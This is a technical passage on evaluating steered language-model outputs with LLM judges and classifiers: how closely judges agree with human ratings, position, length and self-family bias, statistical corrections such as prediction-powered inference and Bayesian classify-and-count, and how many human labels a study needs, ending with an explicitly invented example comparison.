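### Three checks against human ratings

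| Study | Judge | People | Texts | Agreement of judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 30 per person | 0.58 (Pearson) |
| Jafari and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 50 | about 0.70 (intraclass correlation) |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | Qwen2.5-32B | 23 | 296 | 0.55 for concept and instruction, 0.19 for fluency (Spearman) |

The coefficients are of different kinds, so the table doesn't rank the judges.

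In AxBench's check, the texts came from six steering methods on one model. The correlation among the five people was 0.57, almost the same as the 0.58 between the judge and the people. Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and use this to support their own evaluation. The conclusion is plausible, but the check is too small to be strong evidence. If all five people rated the same 30 texts, the 95% confidence interval for 0.58 runs from about 0.28 to 0.78. Since Yang and colleagues changed the concept prompt, the check also doesn't fully cover the judge they used.

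Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the 0.58 compares the judge with individual annotators or with their average. If it refers to the average, the judge agrees with it less than a typical person would, since a sixth person who agreed with each of the five at 0.57 would have a correlation of about 0.70 with their average. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), which used 198 answers with three ratings each, also found that its judge agreed with the averaged ratings better than the annotators agreed with one another. The paper names averaging as the likely reason.

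Jafari and colleagues' check used 50 texts, half from AxBench and half from the evaluation with products. With so few texts, the interval around 0.70 is roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Their version of the intraclass correlation also ignores constant differences, so it can't show whether the judge's average is too high or too low.

The larger problem is that there was only one annotator, a postgraduate student who speaks English as a second language. If other people agreed with this student at about 0.57, as in AxBench, the judge's agreement of 0.70 would be better than a second person's. But 0.70 would be poor if people agreed as closely as in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine people rated 300 responses and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. With only one person's ratings, we can't tell which case applies, or whether the judge or the person is the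 unusual one when they disagree.

### The same ranking with different ratings

The contrastive covariance study has the most informative check of the three. It used ten concepts, six instructions per concept and five conditions, including the unsteered model. Technical failures removed four of the 300 answers. Raters saw the same material as the judge in stages, first the answer alone, which they rated for fluency, then the instruction, then the concept. Two test items screened out careless raters. One was an answer that repeated the same sentence three times, which raters had to score 0 for fluency.

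People and the judge ranked the five conditions in the same order. Two random rankings of five items would match one time in 120, so this is evidence that the judge can tell these methods apart. The order was fairly easy to get right, though, because CCS was well ahead. It had a total of 1.01 from both people and the judge, while the next-best method, Linear-AcT, had 0.50 from one and 0.66 from the other.

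The agreement was much weaker for single texts. A judge can be wrong about many texts and still rank methods correctly because its random errors average out. Each condition had about 59 answers, so if the judge's total for a typical answer is off by 0.8 in a random direction, its average for the condition is off by only about 0.1, far less than the gap between CCS and Linear-AcT. A judge with errors this large would be nearly useless for deciding whether a particular answer had succeeded.

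Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction, and the fluency ratings contain such an error. People gave 77% of the answers the top rating of 2. The judge gave 59% of them a 1, so a paper that counted only a 2 as fluent would report at most 41% with the judge instead of 77%. The researchers attribute the gap to people overlooking small flaws, such as a last sentence cut off by the length limit. The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told people to ignore bullet points, headings and other formatting, because raters otherwise marked such answers down, but they didn't include this rule in the judge's prompt.

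The judge rated fluency lower than people did, but its total for CCS was the same as theirs. Either it marked fluency down less for CCS than for the other methods, or it scored the concept or the instruction higher than people did. In the second case, two errors cancelled in the total, and they might not cancel for another method.

The fluency correlation of 0.19 understates the agreement, because three quarters of the texts share the top rating, which leaves few differences in rank to compare. The concept correlation is 0.55, but people also disagreed with each other about concept. Most answers had only one rater, and where two or more people rated the same answer, they gave the same concept rating only 55% of the time. Some of the disagreement with the judge therefore reflects disagreement between human raters.

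Pooling the methods can also hide disagreement on single texts, as pooling prompts did for judges that choose among responses. Jafari and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the same outputs. Krippendorff's alpha among the three judges was 0.81 over all methods, but ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 for single methods. It was lowest for DPO, the training objective that MetaSteer uses. The judges' ratings separated methods that worked from those that didn't, but often differed on which of DPO's texts had succeeded. Jafari and colleagues suggest that these texts express the concept more subtly.

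*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap when comparing model judges with people. The task was to score whether two records describe the same thing. Three judges' scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with people's scores overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among true matches when the prompts revealed the correct label. People gave the true matches an average score of 9.8, so there was again little variation to predict. The overall correlations mostly show that the judges could separate matches from non-matches.

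How accurate a judge must be on single texts depends on the research question. A judge with loose agreement on single texts is good enough for choosing between two methods with a clear gap. Other research needs more accuracy. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that the same steering succeeds on one input and fails on another for geometric reasons that nobody can fully predict from the steering vector. Testing a claim like that requires a judge that is right about individual outputs, because its errors would otherwise look like variation in the steering.

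### Order, length and family

Judges that compare two texts can favour whichever comes first, just as annotators can. Suppose a judge picks the first text in 20% of pairs regardless of content, and picks the steered text in 60% of the rest. The steered text wins 68% of pairs if it always comes first and 58% if the order is random. Random order removes the steered text's advantage, but the result is still closer to 50% than the 60% it would be without the bias. An evaluator can also run each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie, which would be tedious with people but is easy with a judge. AxBench's ratings avoid the problem because the judge sees one text at a time.

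Length is harder to deal with, because a judge may rate answers as better just because they are longer. The contrastive covariance study's human check and Yang and colleagues' evaluation both limited answers to 128 tokens, which keeps most differences in length small. But the limit also cuts some answers off mid-sentence, and the judge seems to have treated those answers differently than people did.

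A judge may also overrate text from its own model family. This is difficult to prove, because the family's texts might really be better. Suppose a judge gives its own family's texts an average of 1.6 and another family's 1.3, while people give them 1.5 and 1.4. The judge's gap is 0.3 and the human gap is 0.1, so the judge favors its own family by 0.2. Without the human ratings, a reader couldn't tell how much of the judge's gap was deserved. *Play Favorites* (2025), which develops a statistical method for measuring this bias, collected human ratings alongside the judges' scores. It also found that judges' scores track human ratings better on qualities that people agree about.

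Family bias should matter less in most steering experiments than in chatbot comparisons. All the methods usually steer the same model, so a judge biased toward that model's style would raise all their scores. The contrastive covariance study is a good test because its judge and one of its three steered models are both Qwen models. Its method, CCS, also beat the other activation methods on Llama and Gemma, so bias toward Qwen's writing can't explain the result. Some bias between methods could remain if the judge gives higher scores to ordinary chatbot prose, since a prompted model still writes that way and a model with strongly altered activations may not.

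Researchers also use judges to tune the methods they are testing. The contrastive covariance study chose the strength of each method that got the highest judge score, so a setting was more likely to be chosen if the judge overrated its texts. This is a mild form of best-of-n selection in which the same model selects and evaluates. The human check is valuable here because people rated the texts produced with the chosen settings, and their total for CCS was no lower than the judge's.

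### What a judge adds to a classifier

A judge's clearest advantage over a trained classifier is that it can score a concept given only its description. A classifier trained on AG News can't score fishing, dog training or islands, which are all AxBench concepts, because the dataset has no categories for them. A judge can also answer that the concept is absent, so unsteered text scores close to 0 on AxBench, while a two-label sentiment classifier scores it near 50%. And a judge can follow instructions about what to count, such as accepting a concept that appears in an otherwise unrelated answer.

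That flexibility makes results harder to compare, because the prompt's wording can differ from paper to paper. The ratings can also still miss problems that the prompt doesn't cover. For example, the summary that turned criticism of Finnair into praise could get the top rating on all three of AxBench's scales.

A judge also shares the classifier's main weakness, which is that nobody knows its error rates for a new concept, a new steering method or a newly worded prompt until people label some of the texts. Once an evaluator decides which ratings count as a success, the error formula for classifiers applies to the judge unchanged. Setting the judge's sampling temperature to 0, as Yang and colleagues do, makes its ratings more repeatable but no more accurate. Agreement among several judges is also weak evidence of accuracy. In the legal study, the judges agreed with one another far better than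 the annotators did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but still tracked the annotators' average poorly.

An evaluator can learn something about the judge's false positive rate without human labels by asking it to rate texts for a concept they weren't steered toward. If texts steered toward islands get a 1 or 2 for dog training in 5% of cases, most of those ratings are probably mistakes. The contrastive covariance study screened its human raters in a similar way. They had to give a 0 for a product development concept to an unsteered answer to a translation request. But this control makes the judge look better than it is, because a text about islands is an easy case for a question about dogs. Judges more often go wrong on near misses, such as a story about war that mentions space technology once.

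## How can a few human labels correct a large automatic count?

Once people have labelled some of a system's texts, an evaluator can use those labels to estimate the error rates of a classifier or judge and correct its score for the texts nobody has read.

### Inverting the error formula

By the error formula for true and false positive rates (tpr and fpr), a classifier's expected score is tpr × p + fpr × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

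p = (score − fpr) / (tpr − fpr).

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

Saaro and colleagues had people and classifiers label the same stories, which makes their data a good test case. People accepted 87 of the 100 labelled stories by Llama-3.3-70B. Of those 87, the small classifier accepted 60, Llama 3.2 accepted 72 and GPT-5 accepted 75. None of the three accepted any of the 13 stories that people rejected, so the false positive rate in the sample is zero. We can therefore correct each classifier's overall acceptance rate by dividing it by its true positive rate. For GPT-5, this gives 0.797 / (75/87), or 92%. The table shows the calculation for all three classifiers.

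| Model that wrote the stories | People (%) | Small classifier, corrected (%) | Llama 3.2, corrected (%) | GPT-5, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87 | 88 | 87 | 92 |
| Llama-2-7B | 80 | 92 | 82 | 84 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 84 | 82 | 83 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the raw scores range from 61% to 80%, while the corrected scores range only from 87% to 92%. The correction works less well for Llama-2-7B, where the small classifier's corrected value is 12 points above the human value. That classifier accepted 55% of the labelled stories but 63.5% of the full set, and under the formula this whole difference counts as a higher success rate.

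### Why the simple correction is overconfident

The corrected estimate of 92% has a standard error of 4.0 points, so it is less precise than an estimate from the 100 human labels alone, which has a standard error of 3.4 points. The standard error is this large because GPT-5's true positive rate comes from only 87 stories. If GPT-5's error rates were known exactly, its 10,000 labels would give the corrected estimate a standard error of about 0.5 points.

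The false positive rate is even less certain. If it were 20%, GPT-5 would still accept none of 13 failures about 5% of the time. A rate of 20% would lower the corrected value only from 92% to 90%, because few of the stories are failures. The same uncertainty would matter much more for a system that fails most of the time.

Lee and colleagues calculate an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. They also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data for each rate, so that they don't treat a rate of zero in a small sample as certain. For GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 100%.

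The corrected count can be less accurate than an estimate from the human labels alone, because the formula uses those labels only to estimate the classifier's errors and not as direct evidence that 87 of 100 stories succeeded. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction is more accurate, assuming unlimited automatic labels and a classifier that is equally accurate on successes and failures. If the classifier is right less than 85% of the time, the correction does not beat the human labels at any value of p. If it is right 90% of the time, the correction beats them only when p is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark for chatbots.

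### Bayesian classify and count

Bayesian classify and count (BCC) uses the same error formula but estimates p, tpr and fpr together. *Improving Quantification with Minimal In-Domain Annotations* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on hateful and offensive language, where it did markedly better than classify and count with 100 human labels. Saaro and colleagues applied it to generated stories and images.

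The first step is to describe what the human labels reveal about each unknown rate. A Beta(a, b) distribution gives the plausible values of a rate after a − 1 successes and b − 1 failures, if all values were equally plausible beforehand. For GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, the three distributions are:

| Unknown rate | Human-labelled stories | Distribution | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 87 successes, 13 failures | Beta(88, 14) | 86 |
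| tpr | 75 successes accepted, 12 missed | Beta(76, 13) | 85 |
| fpr | 0 failures accepted, 13 rejected | Beta(1, 14) | 7 |

These are the priors, meaning the distributions before the program looks at the other 9,900 stories.

The second step adds a likelihood, the probability of GPT-5's count on those 9,900 stories given the three rates. The count follows a binomial distribution in which GPT-5 accepts each story with probability tpr × p + fpr × (1 − p). For example, if p = 87%, tpr = 86% and fpr = 0, GPT-5 should accept about 75% of the stories. It accepted almost 80%, which would be practically impossible under those values with so many stories.

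In the third step, the program multiplies the priors by the likelihood to get the posterior, the distribution of the three rates given all the evidence. The posterior has no simple formula, so the program draws thousands of combinations of the rates in proportion to their posterior probability. The values of p in these draws show which success rates are plausible. Saaro and colleagues ran this step on laptops.

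GPT-5's acceptance rate was five percentage points higher on the full set than on the labelled sample. A success rate of 92% with a true positive rate of 86% would explain this, and so would a success rate of 87% with a true positive rate of 92%. The inverted formula always gives the first explanation. BCC spreads the probability over both explanations and those between them, and the published figures imply a posterior mean success rate of about 89%.

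### What 10,000 GPT-5 labels were worth

To measure what the automatic labels add, Saaro and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the posterior for p. The sum of its two parameters is roughly the number of human labels that would give the same precision. Subtracting the 100 actual human labels gives the number of additional human labels that the classifier's labels are equivalent to.

| Model that wrote the stories | Small classifier | Llama 3.2 | GPT-5 |
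|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 | 56 | 104 |
| Llama-2-7B | 59 | 77 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 | 64 | 87 |

At best, it took about 95 GPT-5 labels to match one human label. For images, the best result was that 9,900 automatic labels matched 270 extra human labels.

GPT-5 can add the equivalent of more than about 100 human labels when the human sample is larger. In a simulation with 500 human labels, Saaro and colleagues found that GPT-5's labels were worth about 480 more human labels. GPT-5 roughly doubled the human sample in both cases, so it is better to think of a classifier as multiplying human labels than as adding a fixed number to them, at least while automatic labels are plentiful.

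BCC also made comparisons between models less extreme. It raised the small classifier's probability that Llama-3.3-70B is better than Llama-2-7B from 0.00 to 0.74, closer to the 0.85 from the human labels alone. With BCC, all three classifiers ranked the three models in the same order as people did. These results are weaker evidence for the method than they look, because BCC starts from the same human labels that Saaro and colleagues compare it with. A better test would compare its estimates with new human labels.

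Saaro and colleagues list four limits. They built simple tasks to illustrate the method, used weak off-the-shelf classifiers, and still needed people to label texts. BCC also estimates a single success rate for all requests, although their generators were less successful at producing neutral stories than positive or negative ones. Researchers who want to measure such differences need enough human labels for each requested attribute.

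### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate the true and false positive rates at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the classifier's score on the unlabelled texts and add the average difference between people and the classifier on the labelled ones:

estimate = score on unlabelled texts + (human rate − classifier rate on labelled texts).

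For GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, this gives 79.8 + (87 − 75), or about 92%. The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as the labelled texts are a random sample and were not used to train it.

A bad classifier can still make the interval wider than human labels alone would. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a tuning parameter λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (score on unlabelled texts − classifier rate on labelled texts).

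With λ = 0, the classifier has no influence, and with λ = 1, the result is the plain version. The method picks the λ that minimizes the variance. For yes-or-no labels, a calculation without λ gives nearly the same result. People accepted all 75 labelled stories that GPT-5 accepted and 12 of the 25 that it rejected. GPT-5 accepted 79.7% of the full set and rejected 20.3%, so the estimated share that people would accept is 79.7% × 1 + 20.3% × 0.48, or 89%.

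The table compares the methods on these stories. The first five rows are calculated from the published counts, and the last from the published posterior variance.

| Method | Estimate (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 count, uncorrected | 80 | 0.4 |
| 100 human labels only | 87 | 3.4 |
| Inverted formula | 92 | 4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 92 | 3.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 89 | 2.5 |
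| Bayesian classify and count | 89 | 2.2 |

The order of the standard errors fits the theory. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the inverted formula. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

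Lee and colleagues prefer the inverted formula because it still works when the labelled texts have a different success rate from the rest, as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference is biased in that case. The difference matters if the only human labels come from an older experiment, but that experiment probably used a different steering method or strength, which may well have changed the error rates too. Fresh labels for a random sample avoid the problem and leave little reason to use the inverted formula.

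BCC and tuned prediction-powered inference give nearly the same result here. BCC keeps every plausible value between 0 and 100%, which helps with small samples and extreme rates, but it works only with yes-or-no labels. Prediction-powered inference also works with graded ratings, such as a judge's scores from 0 to 2.

### How disagreement between readers limits the savings

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had already combined human judgments with automatic scores using control variates, a standard way to reduce the variance of an average. They shift the automatic scores so that their average over all the texts is zero, then subtract a scaled version of each score from the corresponding human judgment. This removes noise without changing the expected result. The method is close to tuned prediction-powered inference,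 but they also treat each human judgment as noisy.

Their formula for the variance implies that the share of human labels saved is

saving = ρ² × r,

where ρ is the correlation between the automatic score and the average opinion of many readers, and r is the share of the variance in single judgments that comes from the texts. The rest of the variance comes from the readers, and no automatic score can remove it. Chaganty and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can guarantee a larger saving from the same automatic score.

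In their experiments on summaries and answers to questions, automatic scores reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 7% to 13%, because the scores were poor and, for most questions, about half of the variance in ratings came from the annotators. Current automatic judges should correlate better with human ratings, but variance from annotators remains a problem. In the style-vector study, r was 0.24 for sadness, so even a perfect automatic measure of how sad readers find a text on average would have saved only 24% of those ratings.

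In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The savings in their experiments were smaller. This limit may be less severe for steering, since recognizing a science text is probably easier than steering a model to write a good one.

### Why each system needs its own labels

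To save on labelling, an evaluator can label texts from one system and use the same correction for all of them, but only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on every system. Suppose two steering methods both succeed half the time, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 90% on both. Its false positive rate is 10% on the first method and 30% on the second, whose failures are full of topic words. The classifier scores are 50% and 60%. If the evaluator corrects both with the first method's error rates, the results are 50% and 62.5%, which widens the false difference from 10 to 12.5 percentage points.

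In Saaro and colleagues' images, one detector's error rate clearly differed between image generators. The detector, LLaVA, recognized 58 of the 65 correct images from FLUX.1 but none of the five correct images from Stable Cascade.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction shared across models can make a comparison less accurate. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Separate labels for each model, used with tuned prediction-powered inference, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which has the right sign but is too large.

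The error grew because the inverted formula divides by tpr − fpr, which was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting tpr − fpr for each model, along with the difference between the two values and an interval for that difference. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning against a shared correction, but sharing isn't necessarily safe when the interval includes zero, because a real difference can easily go undetected in a small sample.

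### How many texts to label

The number of labels depends mainly on the smallest difference that the study needs to detect. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) describes as an 80% chance of finding a significant difference when the systems really differ. At the 5% significance level, the number of texts per system is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

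where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

| Success rates | Texts per system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of texts needed. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), 69% of the human comparisons surveyed used 100 texts or fewer. With 100 texts per system and success rates near 50%, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 20 points. Saaro and colleagues would have needed about 440 labels per model to reliably tell 87% from 80%. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which only 23% of papers on text generation tested for statistical significance, so readers often can't tell which differences could be due to chance.

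A good classifier reduces the number of human labels needed. When automatic labels far outnumber human ones, the fraction saved is roughly the squared correlation between the two. This is 45% for GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, which would cut 290 texts to about 160, and 22% for the small classifier, which would leave about 225. The correlation is unknown before labelling starts, so it is safer to run a small pilot first or assume no saving.

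Using the same prefixes for both systems can also reduce the number of human labels needed. If some prefixes are hard for both systems, comparing the systems prefix by prefix removes that variation. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two outcomes on a prefix, telling a 70% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 prefixes instead of 290. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found that pairing was generally more efficient on six machine translation datasets, though their theory allows for exceptions. In a paired study, how much labeling a classifier saves depends on how well it predicts the difference between two texts for the same prefix, so a classifier that mostly recognizes easy prefixes will save little.

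One reader for each of 300 texts gives a better estimate of p than three readers for each of 100. If texts and readers contribute equally to the variance, the second plan's estimate has twice the variance for the same number of judgments. Having a second reader label a small share of the texts is still useful for measuring agreement.

### A study design and an imagined comparison

Suppose researchers want to compare two methods, X and Y, for steering a model toward science. They expect success rates of about 70% and 80%, so they plan for 300 human labels per method. They choose 5,000 different prefixes and generate one text per prefix with each method and with the unsteered model. They then score all the texts with a classifier that neither method used for steering.

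The researchers then draw 300 prefixes at random and publish the random seed, to avoid suspicion that they tried several samples and kept the best. Ruan and colleagues instead propose choosing texts that cover the whole range of predicted quality, which gave more accurate rankings in their tests. But they choose the texts by rule, so the formulas for random samples don't automatically apply to the results.

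One group of readers sees one text at a time, without knowing its source, and answers "Is this text about science?" Another group sees the texts from X and Y for the same prefix in random order and says which is more about science, or that there is no difference. The groups are separate so that comparing texts doesn't influence the yes-or-no answers. All readers also give a separate rating for fluency.

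The results below are invented. The corrected rates use the calculation described for tuned prediction-powered inference, with each method's own labels.

| Result | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts that readers accepted | 210 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Successes that the classifier accepted | 189 of 210 | 171 of 180 |
| Failures that the classifier accepted | 9 of 90 | 48 of 120 |
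| Classifier score on all 5,000 texts | 67% | 72% |
| Corrected success rate | 71% | 59% |
| 95% interval | 67% to 74% | 55% to 64% |

Y is five points better than X by the classifier score alone. After correction, X is 11 points better, with a 95% interval from 6 to 17. The human labels alone show X ahead by 10 points, with an interval from 2 to 18, so the automatic labels made the estimate more precise but didn't change which one was better.

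The classifier overrates Y because it accepts 40% of Y's failures and only 10% of X's. The value of tpr − fpr is 0.80 for X and 0.55 for Y, a difference of 0.25 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.37). If the researchers had labelled only X's texts and used the error rates from those texts for both methods, they would have found Y ahead by six points.

Readers also accepted 36 of 300 unsteered texts (12%), so steering raised the success rate by about 59 percentage points with X and 47 with Y.

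In the A/B test, readers chose Y's text in 144 pairs and X's in 104, and saw no difference in 52. Y's lead is significant, even though X succeeds more often. These results can both be right because Y's text usually has more science in it when both texts are about science, but Y also misses the topic more often. X is the better choice for someone who needs as many usable science texts as possible, provided that its fluency is no worse.
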